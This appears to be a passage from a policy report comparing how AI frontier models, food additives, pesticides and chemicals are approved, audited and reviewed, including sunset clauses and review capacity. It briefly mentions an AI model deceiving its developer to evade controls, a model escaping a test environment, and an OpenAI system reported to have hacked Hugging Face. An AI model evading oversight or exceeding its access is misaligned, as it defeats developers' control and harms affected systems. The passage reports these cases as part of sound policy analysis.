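It isn't clear how voluntary the review is. The order doesn't penalize companies that stay out, but Levi and colleagues warn that these companies may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that in June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. It calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified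 criteria".

ARI is campaigning for a federal law, so it has a reason to stress how disorderly the current arrangement is. But the two cases in June are specific, and a company that depends on government goodwill would find it hard to refuse such a request. If ARI is right, the United States has something like an allowlist for frontier models, with no published test for admission. Outsiders could not tell whether the test was out of date or whether officials had a good reason to hold back a model.

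### Independence: standards that developers write themselves

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The law doesn't set any of those thresholds or prescribe a safeguard. The developer decides what its framework says and must then follow it. If it doesn't, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in this group, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

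The law gives company promises a legal force they used to lack, although a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend promising less, because a developer can be fined for not having every model tested by outsiders only if it committed to do so.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act requires the same framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the new office that will enforce the act can also make rules. That might let New York ask for more detail later without a new statute.

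Officials can easily check whether a framework exists and covers every required subject. They can also compare a developer's public statements with its risk summaries and incident reports. Materially false statements are illegal unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit or give officials a right to test a model. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law firm Akerman finds that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks.

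*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 more favorably than ARI does. Its title comes from the principle that Bommasani and colleagues proposed for California. The report says the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. ARI's description is closer to the text of the law, which provides for plenty of disclosure but little verification. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

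Under SB 53's definition of an incident, a developer that loses control of a model must report it if someone dies or is injured. If nobody is hurt, the developer generally has to report only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and materially raised catastrophic risk in the process. If a model broke out of a closed test environment through an ordinary software flaw, that might not count as an incident.

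### Independence: the EU's self-assessment

The EU specifies more of the standard itself but often lets providers assess their own compliance. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration that the system complies, and registers it. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body unless the provider has fully applied the official standards. AI built into a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the assessment the product already needs.

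European standards bodies draft the official standards, called harmonised standards, at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a provider who follows one meets the requirements it covers. These standards matter a great deal when companies assess themselves. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and without a standard each provider has to decide what is appropriate for its own product. A detailed standard would give an inspector something definite to compare the product with.

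Most of these standards are late, which is partly why lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". That complaint seems fair with regard to the standards. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once the standards and other support were ready, and by the new dates at the latest, but Parliament and the Council made the dates fixed. If the standards are late again, providers will have to assess their own systems against the Act's broad wording, or lawmakers will have to postpone the duties again.

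### Auditors

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditor must explain each failure to comply and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. A developer that fails to get the audit can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

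Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier model safety and to be free of certain conflicts of interest, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). These requirements make the Illinois system considerably better than a typical GRAS panel. Still, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

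The larger weakness is that the audit measures a developer against its own framework, so a company with low standards could pass every year. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but that negotiators dropped it after heavy lobbying by industry.

California is regulating AI auditors before it requires audits. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Anyone who carries out audits covered by AB 1405 must be registered from 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

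Neither law requires developers to be audited (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A developer that chooses an audit under SB 813 gets a modest legal benefit, because a court can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive if someone later sues over harm from the model. The state could make audits compulsory later. Newsom ordered officials on 18 September to prepare recommendations on mandatory verification, and by 20 November California had published proposals that included independent monitors inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

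Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature has told a state commission to study how to license AI auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (Barcott, 2026).

### An authority run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, according to a September report by The Information, cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

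The planned authority is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA has real power because brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to it by law, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The planned authority would have no government oversight, and the reports don't explain how it would enforce anything. Stan writes that the developers first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order didn't win enough support within the administration.

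Without that backing, the authority would look more like the flavour industry's expert panel. It could still be useful, because if three companies agreed on one way to test for a danger, their results would be easier to compare, and they could update a shared standard much faster than a legislature. But a developer might be able to leave if a standard became expensive, and auditors would depend on the industry for both their certificates and their fees.

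### Later checks

A mistaken use of the EU's exemption is hard to catch later. Providers of high-risk systems must keep monitoring them after sale, but a provider that has declared its system exempt doesn't have to. If the declaration is wrong, nobody is required to collect the evidence that would show it. National authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they first need a reason to investigate.

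Under the Act, a provider's own assessment of a high-risk system can stand for longer than a certificate from an outside body, even though it is less independent. A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a regulated product. A self-assessment has no end date, and the provider needs a new one only after a substantial modification.

American state laws require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. The review will catch an outdated safeguard if the company wants to find it. Incident reports are not tied to this schedule and are due within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. California also protects whistleblowers who report a catastrophic danger, but its new protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on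 the state's general whistleblower law. The federal review takes place once, before release.

### The case for self-assessment

The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that built it. They know what went into its training and which tests it failed during development. An outsider with a few weeks of access has to reconstruct much of this, which can be expensive. Albergotti (2026) reports in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that METR used about $400,000 worth of AI services, paid for by OpenAI, to investigate a single incident in which an OpenAI system hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

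Verification would cost a company with revenue above $500 million less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, so cost alone is a weak reason not to verify. The cost is a much bigger problem for a state agency or nonprofit that has to investigate many incidents. If the company under investigation pays, it may be able to limit how far the investigation goes.

Albergotti argues that even laws passed in a hurry become outdated almost at once. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The Carnegie report warns that acting too early could entrench policies that don't work, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. On this view, SB 53 is mainly a way to collect evidence for better rules later.

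State audits also face a practical objection. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told California that its laws would add a separate auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. A company that had to satisfy several states' auditors might spend more time on paperwork than on safety. OpenAI nevertheless supported both laws.

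### The case for outside verification

These arguments are better reasons to let companies write the first draft of an assessment than to give them the final say. An auditor doesn't need to know as much as the developer to notice that a test is missing or that a summary leaves out a bad result. A company that can update its framework quickly can also weaken it quickly. ARI contends that in the past two years, each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments, with no external standard to stop it.

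Supporters often compare AI auditors to accountants. Barcott argues that an accounting firm risks its reputation every time it signs a set of books, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. But Andersen was a large firm with a reputation to lose, and it approved the books anyway. Reputation probably helps, though it works better when the client can't choose the auditor. AI auditors also have a harder job, because accountants have had generations to agree on what a sound set of books looks like.

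Independent experts may be hard to find in such a small field. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge but make it difficult to staff an audit with people who have no ties to the company being audited.

ARI (2026) proposes that the federal government directly examine each large developer by testing its models and inspecting its safety practices. Examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private auditors could help, but only the government could impose binding consequences. The proposal would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audit, and it seems the better design if the government can find the staff. Until then, an Illinois-style audit is a clear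 improvement on disclosure alone, because it at least requires a review by someone outside the company.

| Regime | Notice | Independence | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU exemption, Article 6(3) | Entry in an EU database | None | Only if an authority has reason to look |
| EU self-assessment of high-risk systems | Entry in an EU database | None for most listed uses | Provider monitors the system; new assessment after a substantial modification |
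| California | Published framework and model reports | None required; voluntary audits planned | Developer's yearly review; incidents within 15 days |
| New York | As in California, plus a statement before development | None required | Developer's yearly review; incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Published framework, model reports and audit | Auditor hired by the developer checks compliance, not adequacy | Yearly audit; incidents within 72 hours |
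| US federal review | Voluntary, with classified tests | Government tests of hacking ability | None after release |
| Planned Standards Authority | Would set incident reporting standards | Would certify auditors, without government oversight | Enforcement not yet explained |

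## Sunset clauses and what happens at expiry

Most of the AI rules described so far leave a decision standing until someone finds a reason to reopen it. Under a sunset clause, an approval or rule ends on a set date unless someone renews it. Two laws with sunset clauses can have opposite effects, depending on whether a product's approval or the rule itself expires, and on what happens if nobody acts.

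Suppose a country allows a food dye for ten years. If nobody acts, the approval lapses and companies have to stop selling the dye. A manufacturer that wants to keep selling it has to apply for renewal and provide evidence. The burden of proof therefore returns to the company every ten years, whereas on an ordinary allowlist it moves to critics once an item is listed.

Now suppose the dye's approval has no end date, but the law that makes companies test dyes expires after ten years. If the legislature doesn't renew the law, companies can sell untested dyes. Supporters of the law have to win another vote, while opponents only have to delay that vote until the law expires.

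| What expires | If nobody acts | Who has to act to prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| An approval | The product leaves the market | The company |
| An approval that extends itself during a review | The product stays on sale | Whoever wants it off the market |
| A rule, or the legal authority behind it | The duties end | The legislature |
| A rule that renews itself | The duties continue | Whoever wants to end them |

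Readers of a law can easily miss what happens by default, because that often stands in a different clause from the end date.

### Ten smoke flavourings

Food makers can give ham or crisps a smoky taste by adding a flavouring made from condensed smoke. The EU keeps an allowlist of these flavourings, and in 2013 the Commission authorised ten of them for ten years, until the start of 2024. According to the European Commission's *About the Regulation*, only the holder of an authorisation could apply to renew it, and had to do so at least 18 months before it expired.

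Nobody applied to renew two of the ten authorisations, so they ended on 31 December 2023 without any official having to show that the products were dangerous. The holders of the other eight applied in June 2022 and submitted new data. They also had to tell the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) about the studies they commissioned for the application, which makes it harder to leave out an unwelcome result.

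EFSA published its findings in November 2023. According to ZHAW, a Swiss university, it had updated its methods, and for each of the eight smoke flavourings it either confirmed a concern about damage to genetic material or could not rule one out. The Commission refused to renew any of them on 31 July 2024. For one product, the decision published on EUR-Lex shows that some of EFSA's concern was about a part of the mixture that nobody had identified. EU law allows only smoke flavourings that present no risk to health, so the Commission could refuse without proving that anyone had fallen ill.

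This is a fairly clear success, but the flavourings did not disappear in January 2024, when their approval was due to end. If the Commission has made no decision a month before expiry, and the company is not to blame, the authorisation automatically continues for another six months. That happened twice. The Commission then allowed a long phase-out to let producers adapt. Companies had to stop using the eight flavourings in most foods by July 2026, but may use them in cheese, meat and fish products until July 2029.

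### Two and a half years for food colours

Before 1960, the FDA could take a colour off the American market only by testing it and finding it unsafe. The agency estimated that retesting the colours already in use could take as long as 20 years. Rather than wait, Congress moved the burden of testing to the manufacturers. Colours already on sale got a provisional listing for two and a half years while companies tested them. Congress refused the industry's request to grandfather these colours permanently.

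But Congress let FDA postpone the closing date "from time to time", as long as the tests continued in good faith and the delay was consistent with public health. About 84 colours were on the provisional list. FDA granted the first extension in January 1963, just as the original period ran out. By February 1977, it had extended the listings of 23 colours another twelve to sixteen times each. That year FDA said it wanted to "close the books" and would allow more time only in extraordinary circumstances. In 1981 it postponed the dates again, some of them to 1984.

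Much of the delay came from better science, because companies could not finish testing while FDA kept raising the standard. In 1971 FDA asked for studies of birth defects and reproduction, and in 1977 it ordered new long-term toxicity studies because those from the 1960s no longer met current standards. Existing tests had found no harm either time. The new tests were slow, and one design involved feeding a colour to rats before they mated and then to their offspring for 30 months.

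Two consumer groups and two individuals sued and lost in the D.C. Circuit in *McIlwain v. Hayes* (1982). Judge Robert Bork wrote for the majority that Congress had set no limit on the number of postponements, and that FDA had found no sign of danger in the 23 colours. Judge Abner Mikva dissented, arguing that Congress had changed the law precisely to avoid a 20-year wait and that the court was now accepting a longer one. Bork probably read the law's text better, though Mikva probably gave the better account of its purpose.

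A footnote in Bork's opinion shows how much the drafting mattered. In 1962 Congress gave the makers of existing drugs two years to produce evidence that their drugs worked, and gave FDA no power to extend that period. FDA let such drugs stay on sale longer anyway, and courts ruled against it in 1972 and 1979. A firm deadline still needs enforcement. For almost two decades, FDA tolerated sunscreens made under a suspended list.

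In 1985, 25 years after Congress passed the colour law, eleven colours were still on the provisional list. According to a notice in the Federal Register, FDA proposed to postpone the expiry date again for nine of them, including Red No. 3.

### An interim approval that lasted 54 years

Brominated vegetable oil (BVO) keeps the citrus flavouring in a soft drink from floating to the top. FDA once listed it as GRAS but removed it in January 1970 because of concerns about toxicity at the levels then in use, about 150 parts per million. The flavour manufacturers' association, FEMA, asked FDA to allow a tenth as much. FDA agreed for three years, while researchers carried out longer studies.

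In 1974 FDA made the three-year period indefinite. The approval was still officially interim when the agency revoked it in July 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

Once the end date had passed, no company risked losing the approval by failing to produce evidence. Later studies settled the original worry about the heart, according to FDA's *Brominated Vegetable Oil (BVO)*. But when FDA scientists reviewed the file in 2014, they found many of the studies too weak to establish a safe level for long-term use. Government laboratories then did the work that an applicant would normally have had to pay for. Their results, published in 2022, showed changes in the thyroids of male rats at every dose. Bromine also built up in the animals' fat, and FDA estimated that traces could remain for up to 587 days after the animals stopped eating BVO. The agency could not determine a safe level.

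By then almost nobody wanted to keep it. FDA received over 40 comments on its proposal, all supporting revocation. The agency estimated the first-year cost at $6.6 million to $16.6 million. Many drinks companies had already switched to substitutes, which FDA says had long been available. The EU and Japan did not permit BVO in drinks. The cost might have been higher in the 1970s, but that hardly seems to justify waiting half a century.

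### Why officials extend

When an approval is due to expire, the safety review is often unfinished. If the regulator refuses to renew the approval, factories have to change their recipes, the company may sue, and later tests may show that the product was harmless. If the regulator grants an extension, sales continue, and any harm will be spread over many people and many years. The regulator may also have caused the delay, in which case it seems unfair to punish the company.

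Each extension looks like a small decision. In 1974 FDA only had to decide that the BVO studies needed more time, and nobody at the agency ever had to decide that BVO should stay in soft drinks for 54 years.

Some extensions are fairly harmless. EFSA had already published its findings on the smoke flavourings when their first extension began, so the Commission only had to complete the legal steps. For the colours and BVO, the evidence was missing, and an extension reduced the pressure to produce it.

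### Pesticides in the European Union

The EU normally approves a pesticide's active substance, the ingredient that makes it effective, for up to ten years at first and up to 15 on renewal. The Commission can temporarily extend an approval that is likely to expire before officials decide whether to renew it. By the end of 2022, the Commission had extended approval four times for the weedkiller glyphosate, five times for the fungicide boscalid and six times for another fungicide, dimoxystrobin.

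Environmental groups challenged these extensions, and the EU's General Court ruled for them on 19 November 2025. According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025), the Commission may not extend approvals automatically or systematically. It must work out how long each renewal needs and grant that much time, rather than repeatedly granting short extensions. It must also check whether the company contributed to the delay, for example by submitting poor data.

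The American court had accepted a long series of postponements because the colour law expressly allowed them, whereas the European court treated extension as an exception. Its judgments annulled the Commission's refusals to review its own extensions, but didn't take any pesticide off the market. PAN Europe, one of the groups that sued, says in *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides* that dimoxystrobin eventually lost its approval, ten years too late, and that the Commission has kept proposing extensions since the ruling.

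Less than a month after the judgments, the Commission proposed to remove most of the end dates. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argues that national agencies spend so much time on renewals that they fall behind on new substances. Some applicants can't find any member state with the staff to assess their product. If that is right, expiry dates meant to keep removals from stalling are delaying approvals, and farmers are waiting for pesticides that may be less toxic than the ones they use now.

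The proposal would keep time limits for substances with properties of particular concern. The Commission could also select other substances for a full renewal or a narrower reassessment, and it would keep its power to review any approval. Agence Europe reports that the Commission's text limits first approvals to 15 years, so unlimited approval would mostly begin at renewal.

The default is the problem, because a substance without an end date can wait a long time for a decision, as BVO did. In September 2026, 573 researchers and other experts asked Parliament to pause the reform until its effects had been independently assessed. Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026) reports their claim that EFSA itself had said a modest increase in its resources could significantly speed up work on the backlog. More resources for EFSA would be a simpler solution but may not be enough, because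 national agencies write the first assessments, and the Commission says many of them lack the expertise to do so on time.

The Council proposed a compromise on 30 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). Low-risk substances would get unlimited approval. Most others would get 15 years at first and 25 on renewal. Moving from 15 years to 25 would eventually cut the number of renewals by 40%. With 300 substances, for example, agencies would handle 12 a year instead of 20:

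300/15 = 20 and 300/25 = 12

Time-limited approval seems better than unlimited approval because the company has to come back with evidence, although 25 years is a long time to rely on an old study.

The Council hoped for a deal with Parliament by the end of 2026, but that now looks impossible. Sandin (2026) reports in *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid* that members of Parliament have struggled to agree on a compromise. On 23 November, 52 learned societies and medical organisations from 16 countries warned of health risks and called for an independent assessment. Boursorama's *Pesticides* (2026) reported the next day that Parliament would not vote until 2027. The limits of 10 and 15 years still apply until the EU adopts a new law.

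### When the rule expires

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards were US rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals. High-risk plants had to assess their security, adopt a plan and accept federal inspections. The government also checked people with access to these plants against its terrorist watchlist. Congress had made the programme's legal authority temporary and let it lapse.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme, could then no longer inspect plants under it, enforce their security plans or make companies report their chemicals. The watchlist checks stopped too. The plants still held the chemicals. Companies could keep their guards and fences, but the agency could no longer require them to do so under the programme. If a plant's permission to store chemicals had expired instead, the plant would have had to ask the government to renew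 it.

Legal scholars have nevertheless made a good case for temporary laws. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that they suit newly recognised risks, because a legislature can act on what it knows now and decide again when it knows more. Sofia Ranchordás, who has studied sunset clauses in Europe and the United States, also favours them for fast-changing technologies, but stresses that the legislature must evaluate a law before renewing it.

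These arguments mainly concern what an end date makes possible, and they are weak evidence that legislators will look more carefully. A date puts a law back on the agenda, but someone still has to collect the evidence. Legislators can renew a law in one line of a budget bill without reading any evaluation, or let a useful one expire because of an unrelated dispute. Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the law.

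### Approvals, thresholds and statutes for AI

Expiry makes the most sense for approvals of AI models. Both the models and what people know about them change within months. The developer is usually best placed to produce new test results, and the approval ends if nobody produces them.

An expiring compute threshold is riskier. Suppose the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP expired every two years unless the Commission confirmed or changed it. If the Commission did nothing, a model's training compute would no longer require its developer to treat it as presenting systemic risk, so developers would benefit from any delay.

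Lawmakers could choose a different default, such as having the threshold fall to a tenth of its value on the expiry date unless the Commission had set a new one. Developers would then want the review to finish on time. This default suits a threshold meant to catch a fixed danger, but it would make a threshold meant to follow the frontier suddenly cover many ordinary models.

An AI statute that expires in full has the same weakness as the chemical security programme. People would go on using the models, but developers' duties would end. The argument for expiry is that legislators are writing these laws quickly and with little evidence, so some provisions will turn out to be useless. One solution is to make the legislature review the law by a fixed date but keep the duties in force until it votes to change them. This protects the public if the legislature is deadlocked, but it also keeps some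 bad rules in force. It is probably the right choice for duties meant to prevent severe harm, while automatic expiry is easier to defend for requirements such as a reporting form that may go unread.

### A model approved for twelve months

Suppose a regulator approves a general-purpose model on 1 March 2027 for twelve months. It can't copy the timetable for smoke flavourings, because an application due 18 months before expiry would be due six months before the approval began. A shorter schedule might look like this:

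| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Approval begins |
| 1 October 2027 | Developer applies for renewal with new test results, a record of incidents and a list of changes to the model |
| 1 February 2028 | Regulator publishes its decision |
| 1 March 2028 | Approval ends unless the regulator has renewed it |

By October, a hospital is using the model to summarise patients' notes. The developer has also published the weights, and thousands of people have downloaded them.

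The developer may decide not to apply for renewal because it has a newer model to sell. The approval then lapses without any argument about safety, as it did for two of the smoke flavourings. But the hospital still has to test a replacement, and switching the old model off overnight might do more harm than leaving it on. The regulator could bar new customers from 1 March and give existing ones until 1 September, provided the developer keeps fixing security flaws. The hospital should know this schedule before it signs the contract.

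If the developer applies on time but the regulator is late, an extension is reasonable. It should be long enough to finish the review, and the regulator should publish its reasons, including whether the developer contributed to the delay. The developer should not be allowed to take new customers during the extension. US federal agencies already treat cryptographic modules with expired certificates in a similar way. The hospital could carry on working, but the developer would lose sales until the review was finished.

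Suppose instead that the new tests show the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. A grace period would then make no sense, and the developer could switch off the version on its own servers the same day. But if the hospital's doctors can't work without the model, officials will be tempted to extend, as FDA did with the colours, and may not order the shutdown. The regulator should therefore require hospitals and other important users to keep a tested fallback from the start, so that officials can refuse to extend.

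Expiry has much less effect on the published weights, because nobody can recall them. The regulator could still forbid cloud companies from offering the model and businesses from using it. Copies on private computers would become less secure over time if the developer stopped issuing fixes. A regulator deciding whether to allow publication should assume that the weights will stay in use indefinitely, whatever the approval's expiry date.

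## Rolling review and the capacity it needs

A regulator can also use rolling review, re-examining approvals while they stay in force. A hospital doesn't risk losing its model because the regulator is short of staff. But the product stays on sale while a review is late, so nobody has much pressure to finish it quickly. Rolling review works only if the regulator can keep up with the reviews.

### What starts a review

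Some reviews happen on a fixed schedule, which suits evidence that builds up slowly, when no single study is alarming enough to make anyone act. Under a ten-year schedule, FDA would have reviewed the preservative BHA three times in the 35 years between its cancer classification and the agency's new review.

Continuous monitoring means watching data from products in use, such as reports of side effects. It works best for harm that is common and appears quickly, like the tara flour illnesses. An AI developer can monitor a model on its own servers far more closely than a food company can monitor its customers, but once it publishes the weights, it can't monitor how other people run the model on their own machines.

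A trigger is a defined event, such as an incident or a new version, that forces a review between scheduled dates. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certificates for AI systems. Each certificate would have an end date, but an authority could suspend it earlier after a serious incident, a drift in the model's behaviour or a change in the law. Triggers fail when nobody reports the event, or when many small changes add up but none is large enough to trigger a review.

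| Kind of review | Best at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Evidence that builds up slowly | Anything that happens soon after a review |
| Continuous monitoring | Frequent, visible harm | Rare or delayed harm |
| Trigger | Sudden changes to the product or its use | Gradual change and unreported events |

The methods work well together. EU cosmetics law, for example, combines a five-year calendar with a trigger for the carcinogens it exceptionally allows. But all the methods start from items already on the list, so FDA would not have learned from any of them that Americans were missing a better sunscreen filter. To find an entry stall, someone has to look at what the list leaves out.

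### How many reviews a year

If a list has N entries and the regulator completes c reviews a year, a full cycle takes N/c years. For a list of 1,000 entries reviewed at 40 a year, that is 25 years:

1,000/40 = 25

If new evidence about an entry is equally likely to appear at any point in the cycle, it will go unreviewed for twelve and a half years on average. Lists also tend to grow. With 20 additions a year, this one would have 1,500 entries after 25 years, and the next cycle would take more than 37 years.

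An AI regulator would have far fewer entries, but they would change much more often. If 30 models each had three significant versions a year, the regulator would need to do 90 reviews a year. Thirty isn't a high estimate, since Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests frontier models before and after release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total goes back to 2023, when the government founded the centre under another name. Even 40 evaluations in the past year alone would have covered less than half of the 90. The tests also concentrate on national security, so a full review would take more work. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject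 to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) notes that companies take part voluntarily and that CAISI has no permanent legal standing.

The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began in August, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports. If they did nothing else, they could spend 0.4 of a working year on each of the 90 reviews:

36/90 = 0.4

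That is about 21 weeks of one person's time. It might be enough for a standard set of tests, but it leaves nobody to investigate an incident or check a developer's paperwork. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news brief. According to the brief, enforcement is likely to depend on complaints until then, which would in effect make it review by trigger.

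### Pesticides: a 15-year cycle

Under a 2007 amendment to pesticide law, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must check at least every 15 years that each registered pesticide still meets the legal standard. It had 726 older cases to finish by 1 October 2022, or about 48 a year. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) gives the results a few days before the deadline.

| Stage reached | Cases | Share of the 726 |
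|---|---|---|
| Draft risk assessment | 685 | 94% |
| Interim or final decision | 582 | 80% |
| Final decision | 151 | 21% |

EPA had made about ten final decisions a year, and at that rate a full cycle would take 72 years. Including interim decisions is fairer, because they already require companies to change their labels. With those included, EPA made about 39 decisions a year, and a full cycle would take almost 19 years.

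The reviews were well worth doing. In 140 of the 582 decided cases, or nearly a quarter, some or all uses of the pesticide ended. Many others led to lower doses or better protective equipment. Pesticides that EPA hasn't finished reviewing stay on the market, so delays can prolong uses that a review would end or restrict.

EPA blamed the delay on urgent work on disinfectants during the Covid-19 pandemic, late data from companies, lawsuits and the complexity of the remaining cases. It also has to assess each ingredient's effects on endangered species before making a final decision. The whole process usually takes at least four years per ingredient and sometimes over 12, which leaves little slack in a 15-year cycle.

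Congress moved the deadline to 1 October 2026. By April 2023 the list had grown to 789 cases, and EPA (2023) had made final decisions on 20% of them. Three years later, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Opposition Grows to Farm Bill Provision That Postpones Overdue Pesticide Safety Reviews* (2026) still counted final decisions on roughly 150 of the original 726 cases. The group, which campaigns for stricter rules, may have reused EPA's 2022 figure, which is very close. The group says most of the finished cases are antimicrobials and products with low use and low toxicity.

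A deadline that counts every case equally gives an understaffed agency a reason to finish the easy ones first. Three days before the new deadline, EPA issued a final decision on 4-CPA, a chemical that restricts root growth in sprouting mung beans, and found no risks (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*). But glyphosate, one of the world's most widely used weedkillers, was still under review. EPA had announced a new scientific partnership on glyphosate on 22 September, nine days before the deadline (EPA, 2026, *Agriculture News and Alerts*).

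Congress may now postpone the deadline again. *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (Cameron, 2026) reports that leaders of the agriculture committees released an agreed farm bill on 6 December and that Congress has until 11 December to pass it. If the bill delays the reviews to 2031, as the opinion piece *The Farm Bill Deal Is Still a Chemical Industry Wish List* (Common Dreams, 2026) says it would, a 15-year cycle will have taken 24 years.

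The Center for Biological Diversity wants Congress to extend the deadline only a year at a time, and only if EPA reviews at least 100 active ingredients annually. The 726 cases cover more than 1,100 ingredients, so a full cycle would take about 11 years at that pace. A conditional extension seems better than an unconditional five-year extension, but it would need funding. The group says EPA's pesticide office has shrunk from over 900 full-time staff in 2004 to 520.

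Even a completed assessment doesn't guarantee action. In December 2025, federal appeals judges heard a petition to make EPA act on organophosphates, a group of insecticides. They suggested the petition might be premature but worried that EPA had no clear timeline for banning pesticides it found harmful (Atkins, 2025, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt EPA's Pesticide Ban Review Timeline*).

### 62,000 untested chemicals

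EPA's list of industrial chemicals began with a backlog of about 62,000. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, it grandfathered the chemicals already in use, and they went onto the official inventory without testing. EPA had to review new chemicals, but it had no schedule for reviewing the old ones and had to meet a very demanding legal standard to restrict them. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of EPA's asbestos ban, and the agency hardly used its power to restrict existing chemicals for the next 25 years.

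Congress reformed the law in 2016. EPA now has to rank existing chemicals by priority and keep at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way. It has three years for each evaluation, or three and a half with an extension. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must then write a rule, normally within two years, that addresses the risk by changing what companies may do.

By the end of 2024, EPA had issued final rules on five of the first ten chemicals it evaluated under the reform, including a new ban on the one type of asbestos still imported. But the agency chose its first 20 high-priority chemicals in December 2019 and had finished none of those evaluations by June 2023, the latest date the law allowed.

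The minimum pace in the law could never clear the list. Twenty evaluations at a time, each lasting three years, come to about 6.7 a year. About 40,000 of the chemicals on the inventory are still in commercial use:

40,000/6.7 ≈ 6,000 years

Most of these chemicals probably don't need a full evaluation, so this isn't a forecast. It does show that the order of review matters far more than the length of the cycle, because almost everything below the top of the queue will wait indefinitely.

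Reviewing new chemicals also takes up the agency's time. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, EPA completed 135 new-chemical reviews in the 2025 financial year, down from 165 the year before, and its backlog grew by 19. The firm also reports that EPA spent part of 2025 revisiting rules it had already finished. In July 2026, EPA delayed worker protection deadlines for two chemicals, giving companies more time to install air monitoring and safety equipment (Borst, 2026, *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*).

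### DES: reviewed on time and still too weak

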